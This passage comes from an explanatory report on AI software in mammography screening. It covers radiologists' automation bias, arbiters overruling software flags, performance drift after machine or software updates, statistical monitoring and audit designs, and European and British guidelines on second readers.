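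### Following wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), the best-known experiment on the subject, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

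| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which would cause more false alarms in screening.

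The size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be in ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the radiologists were responding to a simulated system. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated wrongly without one.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms without software. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial program's marks displayed, while cameras tracked their eyes. On the 14 cancers the program had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without software to 39 percent with it.

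For 14 healthy women whose mammograms the program had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21 percent unaided to 39 percent with the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, on which the program's marks had scores of only 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read unaided, but only two did after seeing the marks, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

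When the program had missed a cancer, the readers' eyes also settled on fewer points, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. That 6 percent drop seems too small to explain such a loss of sensitivity, so some readers probably saw the tumour and dismissed it because the program hadn't marked it. In an earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with software looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. The same habit would be harmful if the tumour were in the part they looked at less.

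By a rough calculation, automation bias would make a lone reader miss about two more cancers per 10,000 women. In the German third-reader study, the software missed 13 of the 105 cancers that radiologists found, which would be about seven of the 60 in the example of 10,000 women. A person would catch five of those seven at the British readers' unaided rate, and three at the aided rate. The programme would have to weigh this loss against the cancers people find only because of the software's marks. The loss could be larger or smaller in a clinic. Errors are much rarer there than in the test, which may make readers more trusting, but readers also know that real women depend on their decisions.

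AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in Milan in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The researchers secretly shifted 30 percent of the software's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw a wrong rating first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases. When they saw it only after making their own assessment, they still abandoned a correct rating in 61 of 180. Having radiologists read first, a commonly recommended safeguard, therefore gave little protection on its own.

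Heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the software, cut both numbers to about half. But the session with heatmaps came last, when the radiologists had more practice. The researchers had also planted the errors, and the heatmaps could have exposed these in a way they wouldn't expose real errors if they still matched the software's original rating.

### Overruling correct flags

People can also trust software too little. In ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial in which one radiologist with software found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, the arbiters knew who had flagged each examination. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results of their discussions:

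| Who flagged the examination | Women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Software only | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists, without the software | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and the software | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists and the software | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Arbiters were three times as likely to recall a woman when only one radiologist had flagged her as when only the software had. Yet Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports 19 cancers among the 86 recalls based on the software alone and nine among the 263 based on one radiologist.

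The arbiters may have been right to recall so few of the women whom only the software had flagged, although this looks like undue distrust. They may have picked out the 86 most suspicious cases and correctly dismissed the other 1,800. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that the software may respond to signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. Researchers would have to follow the dismissed women to find out whether the dismissals were mistakes.

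#### The British arbitration study

Warren and colleagues had that follow-up for the 50,000 women in their London study. They worked out which examinations would go to arbitration with two human readers, and which would go if the software replaced the second reader. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated all 8,732 cases on their usual workstations. They could see earlier mammograms and the previous readers' opinions, including the software's marks.

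The software had flagged 3,124 healthy women among the arbitrated cases, and the arbiters correctly cleared 2,307 of them, or 74 percent. They also cleared 93 women with cancer whom the software had correctly flagged. The original readers had found 13 of these cancers at screening, 28 appeared as interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round.

The published percentages show that the arbiters were poor at telling correct warnings from false alarms when a cancer was not yet obvious. The software flagged about 105 of the 371 women whose cancer appeared after the screen, and the arbiters overruled it for 80 of them, or 76 percent. They dismissed false alarms at the same rate.

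As a result, most of the software's potential benefit disappeared:

| Of 371 cancers that appeared after the screen | Flagged before arbitration | Recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 51 | 21 |
| One human reader and software | 124 | 31 |

The software added 73 possible early detections, but only 10 of them remained after arbitration. The arbiters recalled about a quarter of the interval cancers that the first reader or the software had flagged. That rate is much closer to the pessimistic assumption about arbiters in Sharma and colleagues' archive study than to the optimistic one in the Danish study.

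The arbiters had good reasons for many of these decisions. Experts could locate the cancer in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84 the software had marked the wrong place. In another 20, it had marked the cancer but also at least one harmless area. Accepting every software flag the arbiters dismissed would have caused about 25 false alarms for each additional cancer found. When they arbitrated the two human readers' cases, they also dismissed about 7 percent of the cancers that the original programme had found, much the same as with software.

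Only one of the 22 had used AI before, and their training was a ten-minute video and 100 example cases, followed by a short pilot. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" the software. Twelve complained that it flagged too many calcifications. The software did not use earlier mammograms, and 12 found it unreliable when these were available. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all the cases arbitrated with software. The arbiters may have dismissed the flags because they saw no change since the last screen.

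De Vries and colleagues saw something similar in Aberdeen, where arbiters dismissed more than half of the additional software flags after looking at earlier images. Of the women they did recall, 20 percent had cancer, close to the centre's usual 21.9 percent. This result doesn't show the imbalance found in Stockholm, so distrust of software may vary between groups of readers.

#### When the second reader knows the first opinion

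*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) randomised whether a radiologist or a commercial program gave the first opinion on mammograms from 220 women, who had 95 cancers between them. The first reader marked suspicious areas. A second reader, always a radiologist, then accepted or dismissed those marks and could add new ones. In half of the cases, the second reader knew whether the marks came from a person or the software. One of the researchers works for the software's maker.

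| First reader | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity after second reader | Specificity alone | Specificity after second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| Software | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |

The second reader mainly found more cancers when the first reader was human, but mainly removed false alarms when the first reader was the software. The gain in sensitivity was small partly because in 13 readings the second reader dismissed a cancer that the software had correctly marked. The second reader never dismissed a cancer that a human first reader had marked.

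The radiologists were quite willing to contradict the software. Their odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the software as when it came from a person. They also corrected more errors when they knew the source (19.1 percent) than when they didn't (13.6 percent). But the program had wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the healthy cases, so there were many errors to correct. The radiologists also had no earlier mammograms, and the many cancers in the set may have made them unusually alert.

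These experiments suggest that experienced readers tend to trust software too much when it marks nothing and too little when it flags something. Both mistakes cause missed cancers. Hiding the software's result until the remaining reader has decided, as the Stockholm hospital now does, prevents the first mistake during that reading, but the second can still happen at arbitration.

### How triage changes what people see

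Triage also changes how often readers encounter cancer. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rarer.

In the early MASAI results, about 1 in 1,000 examinations that went to a single reader led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1 in 14 examinations with the top score. A radiologist who read 3,000 examinations a year, only from the first group, would find about three cancers instead of the usual 18 or so. Cancer is rare in this group and the reader has seen a reassuring score, and both conditions make misses more likely.

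Leaving low-scoring examinations unread makes cancer more common among those that remain. Wolfe calculates that removing half of the examinations from an American programme would raise the share with cancer only from 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Nobody knows whether readers would respond to that doubling or act as if cancer had become far more common, in which case they might recall too many women.

A programme that keeps one reader for low-scoring examinations could mix those examinations with the others and hide the scores. The reader would then see cancers at the usual rate, but the programme would lose the benefit that Lång and colleagues expected from showing the scores.

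### Loss of skill

Readers who rely on software may also become worse at reading without it, which matters if a programme counts on them as a backup. The most discussed evidence is a Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in which doctors had begun using software that points out adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it afterwards.

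That is a loss of about a fifth, but the study compared two three-month periods in one country, and the patients or the workload may have changed between them. Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may have been less attentive without their usual aid, rather than less able. Colonoscopy also differs from mammography because the doctor has to steer the camera as well as recognise what it shows. The study is a good reason for screening programmes to test for lost skill, and they could do this by having readers assess the same kind of test set without software every year.

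### Whether to remove a weak check or repair it

If people mostly confirm what the software has decided, that is an argument for removing them. The programme pays for readings that find little, and women and managers believe that somebody has checked each mammogram independently. That belief may make them less inclined to pay for safeguards such as audit samples. People who read low-scoring examinations also cause false alarms, and they may not notice if the software gets worse. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, who warns that even experienced radiologists used to good software might overlook a change after an update.

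A weak check can still be worth having. The British readers who had seen the software's marks caught 39 percent of the cancers it had missed. Without a reader, all of those cancers would have been missed. Weak checks can also improve. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends that radiologists form an opinion before opening the software's result and record every disagreement, and that hospitals evaluate the radiologist and the software as a pair. Dratsch, in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, suggests showing how confident the software is and making readers feel accountable for their decisions. Few of these remedies have good evidence behind them, and forming an opinion first made little difference in the experiment Pesapane led in Milan.

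The way to decide is to count the cancers that the person alone finds and the false recalls that the person alone prevents. From these, the programme should subtract the cancers that the person wrongly dismisses and the false recalls that the person adds. Existing studies allow a partial count:

| What people did | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read 53,438 low-scoring examinations in Copenhagen | 14 cancers found | 201 false recalls added |
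| Read examinations tagged normal in Germany, with software | 20 cancers found | 1,885 false recalls added |
| Arbitrated software flags in London | 2,307 false recalls prevented | 93 cancers dismissed |

These counts suggest that people are most useful for reviewing what the software flags, and that a programme without arbiters would overwhelm its clinics. Readers add much less on low-scoring examinations. However, the readers in Copenhagen and Germany could know the software's rating, so the low count on these examinations may partly reflect automation bias. If so, a programme that used that count to justify removing readers would be mistaking the effect of the bias for proof that there was little to find.

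A programme can separate the two explanations by hiding the software's rating for a random half of the low-scoring examinations. If readers find equally few cancers with and without the rating, their check adds little and the programme can consider removing it. If they find clearly more when the rating is hidden, their check is worth fixing.

Such a test would need about 270,000 low-scoring examinations in each group. That number gives 80 percent power, at a two-sided 5 percent significance level, to detect a difference as large as the one in Germany, where the rate was 1 cancer in 7,700 normal-tagged examinations with the software's viewer and 1 in 4,300 without it. A country that screens a million women a year could collect enough for both groups in about a year.

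A smaller programme could take archived mammograms with known cancers that the software had scored low and mix them into its readers' ordinary lists. With a few hundred of these, it could estimate within weeks how many such cancers its readers catch with and without the software's rating on screen. The readers would have to know that their lists might include test cases, which might make them more careful than usual, so the result would be an upper estimate of what they normally catch.

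## Drift, and how to notice it when nobody is reading

Trials and reader tests measure software on the machines and patients a clinic has at the time. After a programme removes a reader, engineers will keep updating its X-ray machines, the manufacturer will release new versions of the software, and different women will attend. Any of these changes can cause drift, a change in the software's performance after approval. As long as two people read every mammogram, drift does little harm, and the programme can detect it by comparing the software with the readers. A programme that leaves examinations unread loses that protection and has no reader's result to compare with the software's.

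### The Aberdeen upgrade

The best-documented case is in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, a 2023 study from the screening centre in Aberdeen that later hosted GEMINI. The researchers ran Mia, the program that Sharma and colleagues tested, on 55,916 archived examinations from five machines of one Hologic model. Nobody had evaluated Mia on that model before. This is the British screening programme mentioned earlier, where Mia flagged 48 percent of the women at the manufacturer's standard threshold.

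The manufacturer then used 16,204 of the examinations to set a local threshold. With this threshold, the share of examinations that Mia flagged jumped on four of the machines, each on a different date. Data stored with the images showed that engineers had upgraded the machines' own software on those dates. Mia flagged 8 to 13 percent of examinations each month before the upgrade and 24 to 39 percent afterwards, although nobody had changed Mia. The first human reader's recall rate and sensitivity stayed in much the same range.

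Using separate thresholds for images taken before and after the upgrade reduced the overall share of examinations that Mia flagged to 13 percent. Most of that drop came from correcting the original threshold, because about four fifths of the examinations predated the upgrade. With the new thresholds, Mia flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, compared with 261 for the first reader.

In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) describe the change in the images as hardly visible to the human eye. The machine manufacturer's notes list a higher X-ray dose for thinner breasts and optional changes to how the images show the skin line and implants. Programme staff could not have guessed from this list that flags would triple.

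Changes of this kind are common. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 mammography machines across the United Kingdom in 2023 and early 2024. They found seven models in 36 combinations with different software versions, and clinics had set some Siemens machines to 80 percent of the standard dose and others to 150 percent. They did not run any AI software on the images, so the audit can't show how many of these differences matter. They also report that hospital physicists rarely include image processing in their routine tests, and that engineers sometimes can't reverse a harmful update.

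Even a team that knew about drift could not fully prevent it. Machine updates were paused during GEMINI, but de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier change may already have affected the images. Mia's manufacturer advised recalibrating first, and the team lacked the time and approvals to do it. Mia flagged 14.6 percent of examinations, compared with 13 percent in the earlier study.

### Google's system in London

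Google's study in the English screening service, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested AI software on archived images and then on live ones. On 115,973 archived mammograms from five services, the software had a sensitivity of 54.1 percent, compared with 43.7 percent for the first reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3 percent compared with 95.2 percent. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the software raised cancer detection by about 18 percent and cut reading time by 32 percent.

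The researchers then ran the software silently at 12 sites of two London services, on 9,266 new examinations between November 2023 and February 2024. They had set the thresholds on images from around 2016 and aimed to keep the software's recall rate within 2 percentage points of the first reader's. After about two weeks they had to reset both thresholds.

| Share of women flagged | Service 1 | Service 2 |
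|---|---|---|
| First reader, before the reset | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Software, before the reset | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, after the reset | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Software, after the reset | 6.7% | 10.0% |

The new threshold met the target at one service and missed it by more than 3 points at the other. The software still ranked the examinations as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 on both the old and the new images, counting only cancers found at screening. A programme that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem, because the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

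Newer machines were one likely cause. In the archive, the software flagged 10.9 percent of examinations from a newer Hologic model and 6.3 percent from an older one. The human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of women examined had changed.

Google's researchers used the recall rate to reset the thresholds because they did not yet know which women had cancer. That is a reasonable first step, but a higher threshold can also miss more cancers, and the silent run was too short to measure how many. It included only 73 cancers, so even a measured sensitivity of 90 percent would be uncertain by about 7 points either way.

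### Falling scores are more dangerous

In Aberdeen and London the software flagged too many women. In a live programme, staff would notice this within days, because arbiters would have far more cases to review. When scores fall instead, more cancers score below the threshold, and they go unseen if nobody reads low-scoring examinations. The workload also drops, and recalls may too, which looks like an improvement.

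In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) measured how large such a fall can be. They ran ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme that used three kinds of machine. The best single threshold for all three was a score of 23 out of 100, by a standard measure that weights sensitivity and specificity equally.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
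|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged at a threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Screen-detected cancers missed at 23 | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
| Best threshold for this machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Cancers missed at that threshold | 4 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 33 |

Differences in age, breast density or family history did not explain the low scores on the Philips machines. At these rates, if a clinic replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one and kept the common threshold, the software would miss about 22 of 60 cancers instead of about 2. The numbers are small, and Blum and colleagues chose the separate thresholds on the same mammograms they used to test them, so those thresholds may perform worse on new images. Even with the threshold chosen for Philips images, the software missed about a quarter of the cancers on them. Blum and colleagues suggest that programmes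 may have to stop using the software on some machines. It was licensed for all three makes, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known about the difference.

In a Swedish simulation, three programs needed a higher threshold for Philips images than for GE images, whereas the Swiss product needed a lower one. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, set each program's threshold to match the radiologists' detection rate. When they set the threshold on Philips images and applied it to GE images, the programs found 13 to 33 percent fewer cancers. When they did the reverse, the programs found more cancers but raised 63 to 442 percent more false alarms. One product's response to a new machine therefore doesn't predict how another will respond.

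### When the product itself changes

An update to the AI software can improve its average performance and still miss some cancers that the old version caught. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Of the 737 cancers found at screening, 58 rose to the top score in the newer version and 11 dropped out of it. Both radiologists had given three of those 11 a score of at least 3 out of 5, so those three were not subtle cases. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 rose to the top score and 24 dropped out of it.

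Suppose a programme leaves exams with scores of 1 to 7 unread, as the Córdoba trial did. The update would have cut the number of screen-detected cancers in the unread group from 32 to 10, a large improvement. But interval cancers with those scores would have risen from 61 to 67. A programme deciding whether to install the update needs both counts and a list of the cancers that the update scored lower.

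Developers can also release updates faster than evidence about them accumulates. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a product that its developer updated in the ninth and fifteenth months of a monitoring period. Both updates changed the model's design and added new types of finding, and accuracy improved slightly in the tests. The second update replaced the first after only six months, long before anyone could count the interval cancers that followed the first update's use.

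### The reader was also the measuring instrument

The Aberdeen team could tell that the software had drifted because people had read the same mammograms. The readers' recall rate had stayed steady, so a change in the women being screened was unlikely, and the team could check the new thresholds against the cancers the readers had found. If nobody had read the low-scoring examinations, the team could still have seen the jump in flags but would have had few ways to measure whether the software was missing more cancers.

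*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) also recommends audit samples rather than relying on incident reports alone, because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

Interval cancers take two or three years to count, so until then a breast screening programme has to rely on indirect signals.

### What a control chart can detect

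The simplest signal of drift is the share of examinations that the software flags. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes proposals to track this share with statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that separates unusual changes from ordinary variation. Staff plot the share each week and investigate if it falls outside limits they set in advance.

Suppose a programme screens 1,000 women a week and the software normally flags 5 percent of them. Chance alone gives this percentage a standard deviation of

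√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 0.0069, or 0.69 percentage points.

The chart's limits, set at three standard deviations, are 2.9 and 7.1 percent. If an upgrade tripled the share to 15 percent, as in Aberdeen, the chart would show it in the first week. If the share halved to 2.5 percent, the chance of noticing the drop in the first week would be about 80 percent.

Smaller shifts take much longer to notice. A fall from 5 to 4 percent would cross the lower limit only after about half a year on average. A cumulative sum chart, which adds up each week's deviation from the expected figure, would detect this fall in about six weeks, with a similar rate of false alarms.

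Each machine needs its own chart, because engineers may upgrade machines at different times. If one of four equally busy machines started to flag half as many women, the share flagged across the programme would fall only from 5 to 4.4 percent. That machine's own figures would probably show the problem after a month, when it had screened 1,000 women. Weekly rates vary more than these calculations assume. The London recall rates changed considerably from week to week, so a programme should base its limits on several months of its own data.

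A more serious weakness is that the chart counts flags, and most flags are false alarms. In a week with 1,000 women, about six have a cancer that screening can find. If the software began to miss half of these cancers but treated healthy women as before, the number of flags would fall from 50 to 47, which is well within the chart's limits. A control chart can detect a shift in all scores, such as a machine upgrade might cause, but not that the software has stopped finding one type of tumour.

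#### Looking at all the scores, and at the images

A programme can also track the full range of scores. In *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023), who work for the software company Therapixel, compared the scores from four American centres with a reference distribution. The correlations were between 0.975 and 0.998, and they propose that a low value trigger an alert. This would catch some shifts in scores below the flagging threshold, which a count of flags misses. However, if most examinations have low scores, those will dominate the correlation, and cancers are too rare to affect it much.

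Image statistics may give an even earlier warning. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a system for monitoring chest X-ray software at two British hospital trusts in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. The system reduces each image to a set of numbers and flags images that differ from the rest. It also tracks the software's findings with cumulative sum charts, adjusted for patients' age and sex. Most of the unusual images had quality problems that staff could fix, and the software's findings were mostly stable. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

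The study shows that hospitals can run such a system, but not that it would catch a dangerous fault. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, so the team could not analyse the images and findings from one of the two trusts. A breast screening programme would have to keep images, scores and version numbers for at least as long as interval cancers take to appear.

Luis and colleagues also tracked how often readers accepted the software's findings. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other over three months, and they interpret the rise as growing automation bias. In a programme that keeps one reader, fewer disagreements could therefore mean that the software has improved or that the reader has stopped checking it.

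### What an audit sample can detect

A random audit sample measures missed cancers more directly, but it has to be very large. Suppose software leaves 60,000 examinations a year unread, and 18 of them contain a cancer that a reader would have found. If readers check a random 5 percent, or 3,000, they should find 0.9 cancers on average. If the software's misses doubled to 36, readers should find 1.8.

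| Cancers found in the audit sample | Chance if 18 are hidden | Chance if 36 are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 17% |
| One | 37% | 30% |
| Two | 16% | 27% |
| Three or more | 6% | 27% |

A programme that raised the alarm at three cancers would miss a doubling in almost three years out of four. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it within a year, people would have to read about half of the unread examinations, which would use up half of the saving. Even these figures assume that the auditors find every visible cancer, which is more likely if they read the sample mixed in with their ordinary examinations and without seeing the scores.

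The audit finds more cancers if it samples examinations with borderline scores. In the Norwegian data for Transpara 2.1, examinations with a score of 7 made up 15 percent of those with scores of 1 to 7 but contained four of the 10 screen-detected cancers. If the same held for the 60,000 unread examinations, a sample of 3,000 from just below the threshold would contain about 2.4 cancers, compared with 0.9 in a random sample of the same size.

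An audit of borderline scores can't find cancers to which the software gives low scores. The older version of Transpara gave five screen-detected cancers a score of 1, and one of the triple-negative cancers in the German third-reader study scored 2. A fault that lowers every score could also push cancers far below the borderline. A programme should therefore draw part of its sample at random from all unread examinations, and calculate the overall miss rate with weights that reflect how it chose each part.

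A small audit is worth doing even though its statistics are weak. The 3,000 examinations are about as many as one reader in Norway reads in a year, and would take 50 hours at a minute each. Reading them can reveal faults unrelated to rare cancers, such as blurred images, missing views or implants that the software should have passed to a person. A single obvious cancer with a very low score would also justify an investigation, regardless of the statistics.

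### Test sets, cancer registries and silent running

After every software update, a programme can run the new version on a fixed set of old mammograms with known outcomes. This test is the best way to find cancers that the old version caught and the new one misses, because the set can contain hundreds of cancers. But it can't detect a change in the mammography machines, because the images stay the same. The set also becomes outdated. In the collection that *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes, more than half of the 40,204 examinations came from the Lorad Selenia, an older Hologic model. Mackenzie and colleagues found no Lorad Selenias among their 498 British machines.

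Physicists can test the machines by X-raying a phantom, an object that imitates breast tissue, before and after each change. De Vries and colleagues suggest using realistic phantoms to monitor AI software. The phantom British physicists commonly use is not very breast-like, so unchanged results would not prove that the software still works on real breasts.

Linking the software's scores to a cancer registry shows which unread women later had cancer, but the programme has to analyse the unread women separately. At the rates in the earlier examples, a programme that screens 120,000 women a year and leaves half of the examinations unread would have about 260 interval cancers, including the 18 that the software missed. If the misses doubled, the total would rise to about 278, an increase little larger than the usual variation of about 16. In the Norwegian data, the lower-scoring half of examinations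 accounted for only about a sixth of interval cancers. The count among unread women would therefore rise from about 60 to 78, which is much easier to notice.

These figures assume that every missed cancer is diagnosed before the next screen and that the records are complete. Google's researchers found that local databases could lack interval cancers, and they had to add known cases to match national figures. Results can also arrive late. In a paper published in August 2026, Blum and colleagues had data only on interval cancers diagnosed within one year of screening for women screened in 2022 and 2023.

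Early results can also be misleadingly good. In the Swedish data, Schurz and colleagues measured radiologists' sensitivity as 93 percent after following women for 12 months, but 54 percent after following them for 36. A programme has to compare equal periods of follow-up before and after removing a reader, because comparing three years before with one year after would show a large improvement even if nothing had changed.

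Silent running, which exposed the problems in Derby and London, also works for testing updates. The new version scores live examinations while the old one remains in use, and staff compare the two. This quickly shows whether the threshold needs to change, but rarely reveals cancers that have dropped from the top score. At the Norwegian rates, a silent run on 10,000 women would include only about one such screen-detected cancer, so the programme still needs the fixed test set.

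Clinics usually keep only the processed images, so a programme can't compare two versions of a machine's software in this way. It can instead upgrade one machine first and have people read everything from it until they have checked the scores. EDITH will spread several products across 30 sites, so its images could help programmes build shared test sets for such checks.

### When to bring readers back

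A programme should decide in advance which signals will bring readers back, because managers who depend on the savings will be tempted to wait for more data. These rules would suit the programme in the examples:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Planned change to a machine or its settings | People read everything from that machine until 1,000 new examinations have confirmed the threshold |
| Planned update to the AI software | The old version stays in use until the new one has passed the fixed test set and a silent run |
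| Share of flags outside the limits, in either direction | People read everything from that machine from the same day, and reread what the software has cleared since the last normal result |
| Missing scores, images or version numbers | People read the affected examinations |
| Three cancers in a year's random audit sample, or one obvious cancer | People read all examinations of the affected kind while a panel looks for the cause |
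| Interval cancers among unread women above a limit fixed in advance | The whole programme returns to double reading |

Staff should be able to return to human reading before they have found the cause. At a minute per reading, one person would need about 19 hours a week to read the 60,000 examinations that normally go unread in this programme each year. Returning to human reading unnecessarily for two weeks would therefore take about 38 hours of work, while a delay could leave women with visible cancers untreated for years.

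Some checks need not delay results. In London, the software finished reading a median of 18 minutes after the mammogram, while the first human reading came two days later. A programme could hold the software's all-clears for a day or two and check the figures before sending any letters. If 200 women came on one day and the software flagged none instead of the usual ten, staff would know something was wrong.

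Switching back to software can take longer. After the Aberdeen upgrade, the manufacturer needed images of 35 more cancers to set a reliable threshold. A machine that screens 250 women a week produces images of about 1.5 cancers a week, so collecting 35 would take almost half a year. Programmes could shorten this by pooling images from machines of the same model and software version.

#### The readers in reserve

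These rules only work if enough trained readers are available. With double reading, a programme that screens 120,000 women needs 240,000 readings a year, or 80 readers at the Norwegian median of 3,000 each. If half of the examinations go unread and the rest are read once, there are 60,000 readings, enough work for 20 readers. To restore double reading, those 20 would each have to read about 230 examinations a week instead of 58. At a minute each, that is about four hours a week, which is feasible for a while if they can leave other work.

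The programme could instead keep all 80 readers, but each would read only 750 examinations a year and see about half as many cancers as before. Keeping fewer readers in regular practice seems better, as long as their contracts set aside time for emergencies. Hospitals that are short of radiologists will find it hard to protect that time.

The remaining readers also need to see normal mammograms. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may lose their sense of what is normal, and that trainees need normal cases to learn from. They suggest giving readers some of the images that software has cleared, so an audit sample can also serve as practice. A programme could go further and return to full double reading for one week each year. This would test whether the reserve exists and add to the audit more than 1,000 examinations that would otherwise go unread.

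A programme that can't staff such a week can't treat removing readers as reversible. It would need much stronger evidence before removing them, because the case for introducing software in phases assumes that the programme can go back.

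## What guidelines, regulators and the public ask for

Screening programmes can rarely choose for themselves how many people read a mammogram. Expert panels issue guidelines, regulators control which uses companies may sell their software for, and some countries require one or two doctors to read every examination. None of the official bodies below accepts routine breast screening examinations that no person has read, but they disagree about whether a second person must read them.

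### Guidelines on the second reader

In July 2026, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* contained two recommendations on software. The panel suggests adding software to double reading, but suggests that programmes do not replace the two readers with a single reader supported by software.

Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty, which in the usual grading system means the true effect probably differs substantially from the estimate. The panel had advised against single reading with software by 2023, and that advice still stood six months after the MASAI trial reported its interval cancers, but the panel has not concluded that the practice harms women.

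AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* reports that ten Italian scientific societies recommend letting software decide which mammograms get one reader and which get two, as in MASAI, but advise against replacing the second reader with software. These recommendations look inconsistent, because most women lose their second reader under triage too. The distinction may be justified because triage has been tested in a randomised trial that measured interval cancers, whereas the evidence for replacement so far comes only from paired trials, simulations and working programmes.

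The Italian recommendations are not binding, and staff shortages are part of the case for them. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*, Silvia Deandrea, who heads the Italian Mammography Screening Group, says many regions lack the staff to invite women aged 45 to 49 and 70 to 74. Italy invites more than 4 million women a year, and just over half attend. If two people now read each examination, a 44 percent reduction in readings, as in MASAI, would save about 1.8 million readings a year. Using that staff time to screen more women would be a better reason to accept some risk than saving money, although the benefit would go to different women from those who lost a reader. Paola Mantellini of the National Screening Observatory also asks clinics to measure the software's accuracy locally.

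The European Society of Breast Imaging takes a looser position. In its recommendations, published in *ESR Essentials*, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) describe software as an optional aid that radiologists may overrule without giving a reason in their report. They think software could "at least partly replace one of the readers", but that nobody yet knows the best way to do it. They find too little evidence to recommend any software for tomosynthesis, which fits the higher miss rate for three-dimensional images in Córdoba.

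The society makes monitoring mandatory for any programme that uses software, and gives recall, biopsy and detection rates as examples of what to track. Tracking only those three could miss a rise in interval cancers. In the London arbitration study, readers dismissed 93 correct flags. A programme that lets radiologists overrule the software without explanation may have no record of their reasons, which it would need to learn from such cases.

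### What the British committee wants to see

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, has described in more detail what evidence it needs. Its *Advice for NHS breast screening services on the use of AI* (2021) limited AI software to research "until we know it works". Later that year, its *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021) recommended against using the software in the screening programme. The reviewers found no good British studies and no prospective comparison with current practice, and warned that the software could increase workload and recalls as well as reduce them.

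The committee's *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021) lists its requirements. A formal position statement has since replaced the document, but it is still a useful checklist:

- Researchers test the software on ordinary British screening images that played no part in its training. They fix its settings beforehand and compare it with double reading plus arbitration.
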